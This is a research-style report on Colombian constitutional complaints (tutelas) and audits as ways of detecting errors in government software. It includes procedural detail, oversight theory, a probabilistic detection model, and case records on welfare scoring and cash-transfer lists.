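# Individual constitutional complaints as a way of finding failures in government AI

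## What constitutional complaints and audits are, and how to compare them

A constitutional complaint is a legal action in which a person asks a court to stop or undo a violation of their own fundamental rights. Many countries have some form of it. Colombia's version, the acción de tutela, dates from the Constitution of 1991. It is unusually fast and open because almost any judge can hear one and must rule within ten days. Governments now use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who pays a fine and which file an official opens first, so some of these complaints concern errors that began in that software.

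The main alternative for finding such errors is an audit, a planned examination of a system that does not depend on a complaint. Which works better depends on what the judge or auditor gets to see, how soon they see it, and what they can do about it.

### One tutela from filing to possible review

While preparing for a hearing on 19 September 2025, the defence in a criminal trial in Cali opened the digital case file and found a draft conviction with a sentence of 18 years. The judge had signed it, although neither side had yet made closing arguments. The defence asked her to step aside. She refused, a second court backed her on 7 October, and the defendant filed a tutela against both courts. *STP21973-2025* (2025), the ruling on appeal by the Corte Suprema de Justicia (Supreme Court), gives the dates of each step.

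Filing a complaint is simple. *Decreto 2591 de 1991* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 1991), which governs the procedure, allows any person to file if a public authority has violated or threatens one of their fundamental rights. The national ombudsman can also file, as can someone acting for a person unable to defend themselves. Claimants don't need a lawyer or have to cite an article of the Constitution. They describe what happened and name the right and, if possible, the authority. A claimant can complain orally to the judge in an emergency, or if they are a minor or cannot write. Judges expect people to file within a reasonable time, and in the Cali case the Supreme Court noted that less than six months had passed.

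The claim goes to a judge in the place where the violation happened. Distribution rules then send tutelas against national bodies to circuit judges, and in July 2025 the Ministerio de Justicia y del Derecho's *Decreto número 0799 de 2025* (2025) extended this to acts of the President. Vanguardia's *Gobierno alista decreto que cambia el trámite de las tutelas* (2026) reports that the current government wants to send those to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. These rules only divide the work among judges, and a judge can never cite them as a reason to refuse a tutela. A complaint about a ministry's software will usually go to a generalist who may never have handled one before.

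That judge must put tutelas ahead of everything except habeas corpus. If the matter is urgent, the judge can suspend the contested act on the day of filing. The agency has one to three days to send a sworn report and its file on the claimant. If it misses the deadline, the judge takes the claimant's facts as true unless further inquiry seems necessary. The judge can also rule as soon as the evidence is convincing, without collecting the rest. A claimant can therefore win against an automated decision because a ministry answered late, without anyone examining the program. The short deadlines can also hurt a claimant whose case depends on technical proof, since ten days is very little time for an expert to test a model.

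The regional tribunal in Cali admitted the claim on 9 October, declined to suspend the trial and asked both courts to respond. One replied that an employee had uploaded a draft by mistake, and the other did not respond. The tribunal refused the tutela on 23 October.

Either side has three days to appeal, and the agency must obey the first ruling in the meantime. The higher judge has 20 days from receiving the file to rule. In this case the Supreme Court reversed the refusal on 2 December, found that the draft had breached the defendant's right to an impartial trial, and gave the trial to the next court in line. It also found that part of the draft had apparently come from a chatbot.

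Every tutela ruling then goes to the Constitutional Court automatically. Courts send rulings that nobody appeals the next day, and second-instance rulings within ten days of becoming final. The Constitutional Court therefore receives a nearly complete national record of what people have complained about. That record came to 781,484 files in the first eight months of 2026, according to Vanguardia's *Estas son las entidades que más tutelas reciben en Colombia en 2026* (2026).

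The Court examines very few of them. It chooses them through a step called review selection, which its internal rules of March 2025 describe in detail (Corte Constitucional, 2025). Each month two of the Court's judges go through a range of files. They work from summaries prepared by the judges' offices, requests by citizens, and "insistences", formal requests to reconsider a file that the pair has passed over. Only certain officials can insist, including the Court's own judges and the ombudsman, and they have 15 calendar days to do it. Nobody has a right to have their case selected. The criteria include novelty, urgency, and the need to settle conflicting case law, and the pair can also choose cases because they point to a structural problem or a systematic violation. If the two judges disagree about a case, it is not selected. The judiciary's guide, the Rama Judicial's *ABCDE de la Accion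 de Tutela*, adds that the Court assigns the chosen files at random at a public hearing. A panel of three judges then has three months to decide.

A tool called PretorIA helps sort the files, processing about 4,500 tutelas a day. It works as a search engine that picks out recurring themes, while people still review and choose the cases, according to the University of Oxford's *Colombia* (2026), a country page on AI in criminal justice. There is still a long queue. Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026) reports that the Court's president, Paola Meneses, estimated that catching up would take until 2028. A month later, with the government's draft budget about a third below what the judiciary had requested, she warned that the tutela could collapse, according to Semana's *Probable déficit del presupuesto de la Rama Judicial podría traer riesgos* (2026).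 Judges have a legal duty to rule within ten days, but there must be enough of them to do so.

Claimants who win also have a way to enforce the ruling. The judge can give the authority at most 48 hours to comply. If it doesn't, the judge turns to the responsible official's superior, and after another 48 hours can open proceedings against the superior too. Contempt carries up to six months of arrest and a fine of up to 20 monthly minimum wages. The Corte Constitucional held in 1996 that the first-instance judge imposes the penalty. The Corte Constitucional (2014) gave judges ten days to resolve contempt proceedings, because the decree had set no limit.

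Under Decreto 2591, a review ruling applies only to the case at hand. The Constitutional Court sometimes gets around this limit by extending a ruling to people in the same situation who did not sue (inter comunis effect), or by issuing a structural order, which requires a change to a whole policy or system. But a local judge who restores one person's pension has no obligation to ask how many other people the same program cut off.

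### The requirement that no other adequate remedy exists

A tutela is generally a last resort. The judge must reject it if the claimant has another judicial remedy that would work in their circumstances. A lawsuit that takes years is poor protection for someone who has lost the income they need for food. Even when an adequate remedy exists, the judge can grant a temporary tutela to prevent irreparable harm, and the claimant then has four months to start the ordinary case. Claimants do not need to go through the agency's internal appeals first.

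A tutela also cannot challenge an act that is general, impersonal and abstract, so a claimant complaining about software has to contest what the program did to them and cannot ask the judge to annul the formula for everyone. If the formula is written into a legal rule that conflicts with a fundamental right, the judge must set the rule aside, but only in the claimant's case. In a tutela against a court decision, like the one in Cali, the claimant must also have used up the other remedies and must show at least one defect from a fixed list, such as a decision without reasons.

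The rule can shut out large groups. In January 2026 the Corte Constitucional's *T-008 de 2026* (2026) dealt with tutelas by 60 people against the judiciary's training school and other bodies, and held that the tutela was the wrong way to contest exclusion from a public competition. Anyone counting failures needs to treat such rulings with care, because a judge who finds a claim inadmissible has not decided whether the score, the ranking or the exclusion was correct.

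### How other countries' complaints differ

Germany, Spain, Mexico and India all let individuals bring fundamental rights claims, through procedures often compared with the tutela. The largest difference is when the constitutional judge first sees the problem. In Germany and Spain the complaint goes to a single constitutional court, normally after the ordinary courts have finished, so the error may be years old. Mexico's amparo starts before a federal judge, who can suspend the official act during the case, but claimants generally have to use ordinary remedies first. India's Constitution lets people take fundamental rights claims straight to the Supreme Court or a High Court, but neither has to rule by a fixed date.

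| Procedure | Time to a ruling | Cost and lawyer | Who may file | Other remedies first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia: tutela | Ten days at first instance | No fee, no lawyer | The person affected, or someone acting for them | Only judicial remedies that would work in the circumstances |
| Germany: constitutional complaint | No fixed limit; judgments can take years | No fee; a lawyer only for an oral hearing | A person whom the act affects personally, currently and directly | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
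| Spain: amparo before the Constitutional Court | Often more than a year | No fee, but a lawyer and a court representative | The person affected, the ombudsman or the public prosecutor | Yes, and the case must have special constitutional importance |
| Mexico: amparo | Short limits on paper, usually months in practice | No fee; most people use a lawyer | A person with a legal or "legitimate" interest | Generally yes, with exceptions |
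| India: writ petition | No fixed limit; interim orders can come within days | Small fee; most people use a lawyer | The person affected, or anyone acting in the public interest | Not strictly, though courts may send people elsewhere |

Spain's ordinary courts also have a fast-track rights procedure, which is closer in function to the tutela than the amparo in the table is. India's rule on who may file is broader than Colombia's. This matters for AI because an activist in India who has not been personally harmed can challenge a whole system, which a tutela claimant ordinarily cannot do.

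### Four legal routes

A court ruling against an algorithm is evidence that constitutional complaints can find failures only if the ruling resulted from such a complaint, and many of the best-known rulings did not.

A fast individual complaint, such as a tutela, concerns one person's rights and gets an answer in days or weeks. An ordinary appeal contests one official decision under administrative law. In Colombia, that usually means asking the administrative courts to annul the decision and restore the claimant's rights. An appeal is slow, but it allows time for expert evidence and thorough argument about how the agency reached the decision.

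In a class or NGO lawsuit, many affected people or an organisation challenge a practice as a whole. In the Netherlands, for example, civil society groups sued the state in a civil court over SyRI, a system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud. Such claimants tend to have money, lawyers and months to prepare, so their victories are weak evidence of what a person without help could achieve in ten days.

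In abstract review, a court tests the text of a law, and no injured person is needed. In Colombia, any citizen can ask for it. The Corte Constitucional's ruling on contempt deadlines, *Sentencia C-367/14* (2014), came from a citizen's challenge to an article of the tutela decree. A court can use abstract review to strike down the legal basis of a system without learning how often the system goes wrong.

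The categories overlap slightly. German law, for example, allows a constitutional complaint directly against a statute, and such a case resembles abstract review except in who brings it. Because the routes differ so much in time, money and evidence, each case should be listed with its route.

### What counts as state AI

Colombian courts cite the OECD's definition of AI. Herrera's *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System* summarises it as a system that infers outputs, such as predictions or decisions, from the data it receives. This covers chatbots and machine learning, but arguably not a fixed formula that adds up points for a household's income and floor material, or a program that issues a fine whenever two databases disagree.

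This report uses "state AI" broadly to mean any software that makes or shapes an official decision. In Colombia, this includes PretorIA, PRiSMA (a machine-learning tool that estimated whether an accused person would reoffend), and the chatbots that Bogotá's government uses to answer residents' questions.

The definition should include software that follows fixed rules, because the person affected usually cannot tell it from a trained model. The refusal letter looks the same, and the person has the same trouble finding out the reason for it. Many of the faults are also the same, such as an out-of-date record, a threshold in the wrong place, or an official who approves whatever the screen shows. The drawback of this wide definition is that it groups together systems whose errors may not be equally easy to trace. Someone who obtains a fixed rule can follow it by hand, step by step, while a trained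 model may contain no single line that explains the result. Success in tracing an error in simple software is therefore only weak evidence that a court could do the same with a trained model, so the report should state the type of software for each case, along with the route.

### Three kinds of audit

National audit offices, such as Britain's National Audit Office, examine how government spends money and runs its programmes. They choose their subjects in advance, usually by size and risk, and the law gives them access to an agency's records and staff. They can look at thousands of decisions that nobody has contested. They normally report to parliament and make recommendations, which an agency can accept and then fail to carry out.

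Agencies also audit themselves through internal audit units, impact assessments before launch, or routine checks on accuracy. They have the best access to the data but also the most reason to keep quiet about the result. Self-examination can still lead to action. For example, according to the University of Oxford page, Colombia's Prosecutor General's Office suspended PRiSMA because of the high risk of bias in how it worked.

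In outside technical testing, researchers, journalists or hired specialists run a system or analyse its data to see how it behaves. If they don't have the code, they may only be able to enter invented cases and compare the results. Their findings can be the most exact of the three, but testers usually need the agency's cooperation or a law that requires it to give them access. A complaint can compel that access. Colombia's Constitutional Court, for example, held that the authorities had violated a claimant's right of access to public information by refusing to disclose the source code of a public health app.

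### Five measures

Detection delay is the time from the first harm to the first official finding that something was wrong. The finding is usually easy to date because a court or auditor signs it, but the date of the first harm often has to be estimated, for example by using the day an agency switched the system on.

The share of failures found is harder to measure, because it depends on what counts as one failure. Suppose a program wrongly refuses a benefit to 1,000 people, and 40 of them file complaints. Judges uphold 24, declare ten inadmissible and reject six on the merits. If each wrong refusal counts as a failure, the complaints found 2.4% of them. If each defect in the program counts as a failure, all 1,000 refusals came from one faulty line of code, and one of the 24 rulings identified it, the complaints found the only failure. Both counts are legitimate, but they should not be mixed.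 Complaints alone will never reveal the total of 1,000, but an auditor can estimate it by checking a random sample of refusals.

A false alarm is a claim of error where the decision was correct. In the same example, judges decided 30 claims on the merits, and six of these were false alarms, a rate of 20%. Counting every lost case would raise the rate to 40%, but would wrongly treat the ten inadmissible claims as groundless. Audits also raise false alarms, when an agency can explain an apparent error with a file the auditor did not see.

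The remaining measures are whether anyone identified the cause and whether anyone corrected the system. A judge can order an agency to pay a claimant without knowing why it stopped paying. The agency can obey by changing that claimant's record by hand, which leaves the fault in place for everyone else.

The Cali tutela shows that these measures can give conflicting results. The Supreme Court's finding came 74 days after the hearing for which the defence was preparing, which is quick, but there would have been no finding if the defendant had accepted the first refusal. Until 2 December the complaint would have counted as a false alarm. On the cause, the trial court explained the upload as a clerical mistake, and the Supreme Court inferred the use of a chatbot from the wording of the draft, which still contained the program's offer to write more. The Supreme Court moved the trial to another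 court and urged the first one to follow the judiciary's rules on AI. It did not order a search of that court's other drafts, so the share of failures found remains unknown.

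## Theory: which errors complaints reveal and which they miss

Which errors complaints reveal depends heavily on what the affected person can see. The defence lawyers in Cali found the draft conviction because they opened the case file before the hearing. If the court had kept the draft off the file until after closing arguments, the defendant would probably never have known about it, and no judge would have looked into it. Social scientists and lawyers studied this problem long before governments used chatbots. Their theories lead to a simple calculation of when complaints are likely to find an error and when a random audit is the better choice.

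### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the US Congress can supervise federal agencies. In a police patrol, legislators examine a sample of agency activity on their own initiative, looking for violations. With a fire alarm, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups check on agencies and call for help when something goes wrong. An audit is a police patrol, while a tutela works like a fire alarm, except that a judge responds instead of a legislator.

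McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, although critics at the time thought it was neglecting oversight because it carried out few patrols. Patrols spend time on decisions that have nothing wrong with them, while other people do most of the work involved in an alarm. Statutes also tend to state their goals vaguely, and a complaint shows legislators where an agency's reading of the law is hurting someone.

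The argument is about what suits Congress, and it assumes that legislators want credit from the people they help and that agencies fear what Congress can do to them. A violation that harms nobody able to complain loses a legislator few votes, so on this account Congress has little reason to mind missing it. But missing such violations is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how many people a benefits program has wrongly refused. Congress's preference for alarms is therefore weak evidence that alarms find more errors.

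The main reply concerns whether anyone should believe the alarm. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models a legislator who must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing its effects. An informed outsider, who may be lying, tells the legislator that the proposal is better or worse than the existing policy. The legislator can learn from this message if lying carries a penalty, if someone has taken a costly action that the legislator can observe, if the outsider probably wants the same outcome as the legislator, or if a third party may reveal the truth. In most situations no single condition is necessary, but the legislator learns nothing if none of them holds.

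A tutela meets some of these conditions. The agency reports under oath, so it has to check the claimant's story and faces a penalty for lying about it, but it is also the accused party. The claimant and the judge often want different things, since a person who has lost a pension wants it back whether or not the rules entitle them to it. Free filing makes a tutela easy to use, but it also means the judge can infer very little from the fact that one person has filed.

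### How an injury becomes a claim

Fire-alarm theory starts with someone who already knows that something is wrong. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) examines how people get to that point and divides the process into naming, blaming and claiming.

Naming means recognising an experience as an injury. Their example is shipyard workers who assumed that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped seeing this as normal. Blaming means holding someone else responsible and believing something could be done about it. Claiming means telling the person or organisation held responsible and asking for a remedy. A dispute arises if the other side refuses, offers only part of what the claimant wants, or delays so long that the claimant takes it as a refusal.

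Most injuries drop out at the early stages, according to Felstiner and colleagues. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain about it. Someone who receives an automated refusal letter without reasons may think that they filled in the form badly. The tutela partly makes up for this because claimants don't have to know that a program made the decision, but it cannot help people who think the refusal was correct.

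Felstiner and colleagues argued that waiving fees and simplifying procedure help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. They suspected that if education and social position affect who gets that far, easier access to court may widen the gap between those people and everyone else. Their article is a framework for research and does not measure how many people drop out at each stage. Measuring this is hard because asking people whether they have been injured can change their answer. For some injuries, they suggested what is in effect an audit. For example, researchers could identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts, without relying on the buyers to notice.

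They also expected courts to turn shared problems into individual ones. Some victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it is made, but a court will usually award them money. Individual problems can also become shared ones. A woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, and hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. The broadcast made more women willing to talk about searches that had already happened, so a sudden rise in complaints does not have to mean a rise in errors.

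Later scholars objected that the sequence is too neat. Catherine Albiston, Lauren Edelman and Joy Milligan (2014), in *The Dispute Tree and the Legal Forest*, proposed a branching tree instead, because people also settle grievances outside the law, act together, or get a remedy without ever making a formal claim. The objection is fair, and it makes complaint counts harder to interpret. When an agency corrects a wrong refusal at its counter, no court will record the error, even though the person was not silenced.

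### Which claims reach a ruling

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the disputes that reach judgment are an unrepresentative sample of all disputes. In their model, each side estimates the claimant's chance of winning, with some error, and both would save money by settling. They go to trial only if the claimant's estimate exceeds the defendant's by enough to outweigh that saving. If 1,000 dollars are at stake and a trial would cost the two sides 300 dollars more in total than a settlement, the claimant's estimate has to be more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

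Such large disagreements are rare when the facts clearly favour one side and more common when the case is close to the legal standard, where a small misjudgement can change the expected winner. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. As the parties' estimates improve, the share of trials that claimants win approaches one half, whether the defendants as a group behave well or badly. If this is right, a 50% success rate against a ministry is almost no evidence of how often the ministry makes mistakes.

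Priest and Klein's result requires that both sides have equal stakes and are equally good at predicting the judge. Steven Shavell (1996) showed that if one side has private information, any success rate is possible. His assumption fits better than theirs when an agency knows how its own program works and the claimant doesn't. But Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee found in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that under plausible conditions the selection is only partial, so a change in the success rate still carries some information about the underlying disputes.

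How much of this applies depends on the procedure. A tutela is so cheap and quick that neither side saves much by settling, and a ministry that misses the deadline may never have estimated its chances of winning. First-instance tutela rulings should therefore include many easy cases that would have settled under other procedures. But agencies sometimes give in after a claim arrives, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide.

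The selection is much stronger in the highest courts. Colombia's Constitutional Court looks for structural problems when it chooses cases, so a researcher who reads only its rulings will overestimate how common such problems are. The same warning applies to Spain's Constitutional Court, which also chooses cases for their wider importance.

### A model of detection

These theories describe losses at successive steps, and multiplying the steps together shows how much they matter. Let N be the number of decisions that a program makes and e the share that are wrong. Let a be the chance that the affected person notices the error, b the chance that someone who has noticed files a complaint, and r the chance that the judge who gets the complaint recognises a fault in the system. The expected number of recognised complaints is

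N × e × a × b × r.

If people complain independently and each complaint is a rare event, the chance of at least one recognised complaint is about 1 − exp(−λ), where λ is the expected number of recognised complaints. An auditor who draws n files at random and recognises every error in them finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n, where e is the share of files that contain an error.

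In a hypothetical program that makes a million decisions, each error has a 0.5% chance of leading to a complaint (a × b = 0.005), and the auditor reads 300 files.

| Error rate | Wrong decisions | Expected complaints about them | Chance that complaints reveal the fault, r = 1 | Same, r = 0.1 | Chance that the audit finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 50 | Almost 100% | 99% | 95% |
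| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 39% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 5% | 3% |

Complaints and the audit both work when errors are common, but complaints do much better when errors are rare, as long as judges recognise system faults. Most of that advantage disappears if judges recognise only one system fault in ten.

When the error rate is small, it affects both methods in nearly the same way, so it has little effect on the comparison. Complaints are more likely to find the fault whenever N × a × b × r is larger than n. In the example, N × a × b × r is 5,000 when r is 1, so complaints are about as likely to find the fault as a random audit of 5,000 files. When r is 0.1, the equivalent audit is 500 files. For a town's program that makes 20,000 decisions a year, the figure is at most 100, so an audit of 300 files is the better method at any error rate. Complaints are most useful for large national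 systems.

The value of r is probably the hardest to guess. It could be very low, because judges can decide a tutela without examining the program. In the earlier example of 40 complaints, only one ruling identified the faulty line of code, so r was 2.5%. At that rate, the complaints about the invented program would be equivalent to checking 125 files, fewer than the audit would check.

The audit formula also overstates the chance of detection, because it holds only if auditors recognise the errors they see. If they recognise only half, the audit's chance of finding at least one error falls from 95% to 78%. They may recognise none if the error is in the record itself. If a file lists a dead man's income as his widow's, it can look consistent to an auditor who compares it with the same database, while the widow knows at once that it is wrong. And an auditor who finds a single bad file in 300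 may attribute it to a clerk's mistake, just as a judge might.

A random audit can also estimate the total number of errors, which complaints alone cannot do. If 300 random files contain three errors, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the true error rate is between about 0.2% and 2.9%, or 2,000 to 29,000 errors in a million decisions. Fifty complaints could come from 10,000 errors of which people reported one in 200, or from 1,000 errors of which they reported one in 20, and nothing in the complaints shows which is the case. However, an audit of 300 files that finds no errors doesn't rule out a 1% error rate, because a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

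Complaints can reveal a fault sooner than periodic audits. If the million decisions are spread evenly over a year and 50 people complain, the first complaint will concern an error made, on average, about a week after the fault began. If r is 0.1, the first recognised complaint will concern an error made about ten weeks in. Filing and ruling add some weeks to both figures. An auditor who visits every three years will arrive, on average, 18 months after a fault that starts at a random moment.

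A complaint can also improve an audit. Suppose that the 100 errors in the last row of the table all fall among the 10,000 applicants from one district. A random sample of 300 files from the whole million has a 3% chance of including at least one of these errors. If a complaint leads the auditor to draw all 300 files from that district, the chance rises to 95%.

### Errors that nobody notices or wants to report

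If a is zero, the expected number of complaints is zero, however many decisions the program makes and however open the courts are. This happens when nobody tells the person what the software did. For example, people whom the Dutch system SyRI flagged as fraud risks did not know they had been flagged. If a program leaves an eligible family off a list of people to contact, the family may receive no letter to contest. A random audit works as well for these errors as for any others, if the auditor has access to the records.

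The average number of complaints per fault can hide this problem. The table assumes that every error has the same small chance of leading to a complaint. Suppose instead that one fault in ten is easy to see and leads to 500 complaints, while the other nine are invisible and lead to none. The average is still 50 complaints per fault, but complaints reveal only 10% of the faults, whereas the formula predicted nearly all of them. This is a realistic worry for software, because people affected by the same defect tend to receive the same letter, or no letter. The independence assumption is therefore probably the weakest part of the model when it is applied to software.

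Some errors go unreported because the people who notice them benefit. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that provide services. Clients complain when an agency denies them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one they should not have had, much as students complain only about grades that are too low. Complaints may therefore give a fair picture of wrong refusals but leave out wrong approvals. A judge who sees only complaints could conclude that a program is too strict when it wrongly approves as many people as it wrongly refuses.

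One-sided complaints can change how officials behave. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, argue that when outside information comes mainly from one side, political control becomes lopsided too. An agency that gets into trouble only for refusals has a reason to approve doubtful cases. In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, Prendergast uses the Los Angeles police to illustrate a choice between two flawed kinds of oversight. Outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated, while the internal overseers that agencies use tend to be biased against the public they serve. If Prendergast is right about internal overseers, an agency's own auditors may look harder for overpayments than for wrongful refusals, even though they could find both.

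### Complaints from people whom the agency treated correctly

So far the model has included only complaints about real errors. People also complain about correct decisions, because they misunderstood the rules or hope the judge will be lenient. Suppose that one in 10,000 people with a correct decision complains. At a 1% error rate, the invented program produces 99 unfounded complaints and 50 real ones, so about a third are justified. At a 0.01% error rate, it produces 100 unfounded complaints and, on average, half a real one, so only about one in 200 is justified, even though people are as honest as before.

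This probably lowers r as well. A judge who has rejected many complaints about the same program may stop looking closely at new ones. Cameron and Gordon describe a similar problem among judges, drawing on work by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec. An appeals judge can dissent to alert a higher court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine, but if the judge also dissents over small departures, the higher court may begin to ignore the dissents. A fee would deter some weak complaints, but it would also deter people who have just lost their income, whose complaints the system most needs.

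### Testing whether one group complains more than expected

Judges read complaints one at a time, which is partly why r is low. An analyst who pools them may see a pattern that no single judge could. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for such patterns, which compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. If rural applicants are 10% of all applicants but file 20% of the complaints, they file twice the expected share.

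The analyst first chooses a threshold, such as 1.5 times the expected share, and then checks each group as the reports come in. Repeated checking can cause false alarms, because a long enough series of reports will eventually show a striking pattern by luck. Dai and colleagues compare several tests that account for this. In the one they found most practical, an imaginary gambler bets on whether each new report will come from the group, at odds that favour the gambler only if the group really exceeds the threshold. The analyst flags the group only when the gambler's money has grown by a set multiple, which is larger when there are more groups. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the risk of ever wrongly flagging any of them, the money has to grow 290-fold.

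Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. With the threshold set at twice the expected share, the gambling test flagged males aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, received by 23 March 2021. Other researchers later confirmed that young men were at higher risk. This result shows that a pooled test can be fast, but the task was easier because Dai and colleagues had already limited the data to reports that mentioned myocarditis. An analyst in early 2021 would have needed some other reason to look for that condition, such as the first published case studies.

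The second trial used real mortgage refusals by three large US lenders and simulated who would have reported them. The aim was to find groups whose applicants were refused unusually often despite healthy finances. With a threshold of 1.2, the gambling test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag a first group, depending on the reporting pattern, and that group's true risk was about 65% to 70% above average. With a threshold of 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports.

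Inferring a group's high risk of harm from its large share of reports requires assuming a limit on how much more readily the group reports. Dai and colleagues define a group's reporting ratio as its rate of reports divided by its true rate of harm. If the group's ratio is at most k times the ratio for the whole population, and its share of reports is at least β times the expected share, then its risk of harm is at least β/k times the average. For the rural applicants, β is 2. If they report at most 1.25 times as readily as the whole population, their risk is at least 1.6 times the average. If they may report twice as readily, the lower bound is just the average, so the test gives no evidence that their risk is higher than average.

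Estimating the absolute rate of harm requires stronger assumptions. The analyst needs to know how often harmed and unharmed members of the group report, relative to the average reporting rate. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a group files 50% more reports than expected, its unharmed members report at the average rate, and its harmed members report at twice that rate. At least half of the group must then have been harmed. The analyst cannot get these reporting rates from complaints alone and has to estimate them from other data or defend a guess.

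Underreporting is the greater danger. A group that suffers three times the average harm but reports a fifth as readily will file only 60% of its expected share of complaints, so the test will never flag it. Felstiner and colleagues worried about such groups, whose members do not recognize that they have been harmed or do not think anyone would help. The test will also miss a fault that affects every group equally, since it raises the number of complaints without changing any group's share. And a broadcast like the one in Chicago could push a group over the threshold with no change in how the system treats it.

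Complaints can also be compared across groups that aren't demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and the equivalent for government software might be the version of the program or the office that entered the data. This seems the most promising use for constitutional complaints, because people's readiness to complain is less likely to differ by software version than by income or education. Colombia's Constitutional Court already receives almost every tutela ruling, but an analyst would also need to know which program made each decision and how many people each version had dealt with. The complaints would also have to include enough real errors. At a 1% error rate, the invented program yields about 150 complaints, more than the vaccine test needed but far fewer than the mortgage tests needed. At a 0.01% error rate, it yields about 100, nearly all of them unfounded,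 so any pattern in them would mostly reflect differences in people's readiness to complain.

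## Case records: welfare scores and benefit lists

Four tutelas that reached the Constitutional Court exposed faults in Colombia's cash transfer programmes. The faults were often not the ones the claimants had described, and the courts left some of the strongest signs of error unexamined. In theory, complaints should be a good way to find such faults, because the programmes apply the same rules to millions of households and a family that goes without the money has good reason to ask why.

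### From a household survey to a payment

Sisbén is the national register that Colombia uses to rank households for social programmes. A municipal surveyor visits the home and records who lives there, what the housing is like and what the household spends. The municipality sends the answers to the National Planning Department, which checks them and publishes a result. Sisbén III gave poorer households lower scores. Sisbén IV, in force since March 2021, sorts households into group A (extreme poverty), B (moderate poverty), C (vulnerable to poverty) and D (neither poor nor vulnerable). Each group has numbered levels, from A1 for the poorest to D21.

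A place in group A does not entitle anyone to money, because each programme decides which results it accepts. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-159 de 2023* (2023) lists the other legal rules. Anyone can ask for a survey, and anyone who disagrees with the recorded data can ask for a new one. People must also keep their own information up to date, and agencies rely on this duty when a claimant says the register is wrong.

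Ingreso Solidario, an emergency programme that the government created in April 2020, at first paid 160,000 pesos per household. People could not apply for it, and the Planning Department built a master list by computer instead. *Sentencia T-312/21* (2021), a ruling of the Corte Constitucional, describes the steps. The department took the most recent Sisbén records and linked them to other databases with a phonetic algorithm, which helps match records that spell a person's name differently. It then removed every household with a member in any of four other cash programmes, as well as people recorded as dead, people earning more than four minimum wages, and people with more than five million pesos in the bank.

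The programme's first phase accepted households with Sisbén III scores below 30, if their survey dated from January 2017 or later, and households in Sisbén IV groups A, B and C1 to C5. In 2022 the programme added households from group A only. The list had 3,281,504 households and the budget covered about three million, so a family could meet every criterion and still get nothing. The programme notified only the families who got in, by text message.

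Familias en Acción supports poor families with children. For its fourth phase, in 2021 and 2022, the Department for Social Prosperity, which by then also ran Ingreso Solidario, drew up a list of families from Sisbén IV. Municipalities then called those families in to register. The software that produced the lists for both programmes followed fixed rules. The courts did not examine how the Sisbén IV result was calculated, so whether it comes from a fixed formula or a trained model made no difference to how they handled the claims.

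### Records that did not match the household

A 61-year-old street vendor in Bucaramanga, registered as a victim of forced displacement, filed a tutela on 30 June 2020. He was president of his neighbourhood council and said that neither he nor the 800 families in the neighbourhood had received any pandemic aid. Two local courts told him he should have signed up for it. The Corte Constitucional ruled on 15 September 2021 that Ingreso Solidario did not require anyone to sign up. It still denied his claim, because a member of his household was already receiving Familias en Acción and his last survey, from May 2015, was too old. His score of 22.05 would otherwise have been low enough.

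It is not clear that this was his household. The 2015 survey listed two other people, while the national register of victims listed eight. He told the Court that he was staying with an unrelated family and had two girls in his care. The Department for Social Prosperity agreed that its records showed a different household from the one he described, but argued that only he could have reported the change. The woman who received the other benefit appeared in both databases, which supports the Court's reading, but neither entry proves that she still lived with him in 2020. The Court in effect treated the survey as too old to qualify him, yet relied partly on the household listed in that survey to exclude him. It did not order the agencies to do anything and urged him to ask for a new survey.

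The Court held that the claimant could not act for the 800 families, because he had not identified them or shown that they were unable to sue for themselves. This is a sensible rule about who may file, but it meant that the Court ruled only on his own file even though he had reported a pattern.

Much stronger evidence of bad data came from 24 women who filed together on 16 October 2020. Most of them headed households and had worked as domestic employees or street sellers until the pandemic, and 14 were Venezuelan migrants with regular status. They asked for a place in Ingreso Solidario and for an explanation of how the government had chosen the recipients. The Corte Constitucional ruled on 16 May 2023. In one paragraph near the end, with a long footnote, it noted that the women's Sisbén certificates and the agency's records did not agree. There were seven such women:

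| Score on the woman's certificate | What the agency's records showed |
|---|---|
| 25.73 | 35.44 |
| 28.94 | 65.58 |
| 31.38 | 49.71 |
| 28.18 (confirmed by the city of Cali) | No record |
| 31.81 (confirmed by the city of Cali) | No record |
| 48.13 (confirmed by the city of Cali) | No record |
| Score not given | No record |

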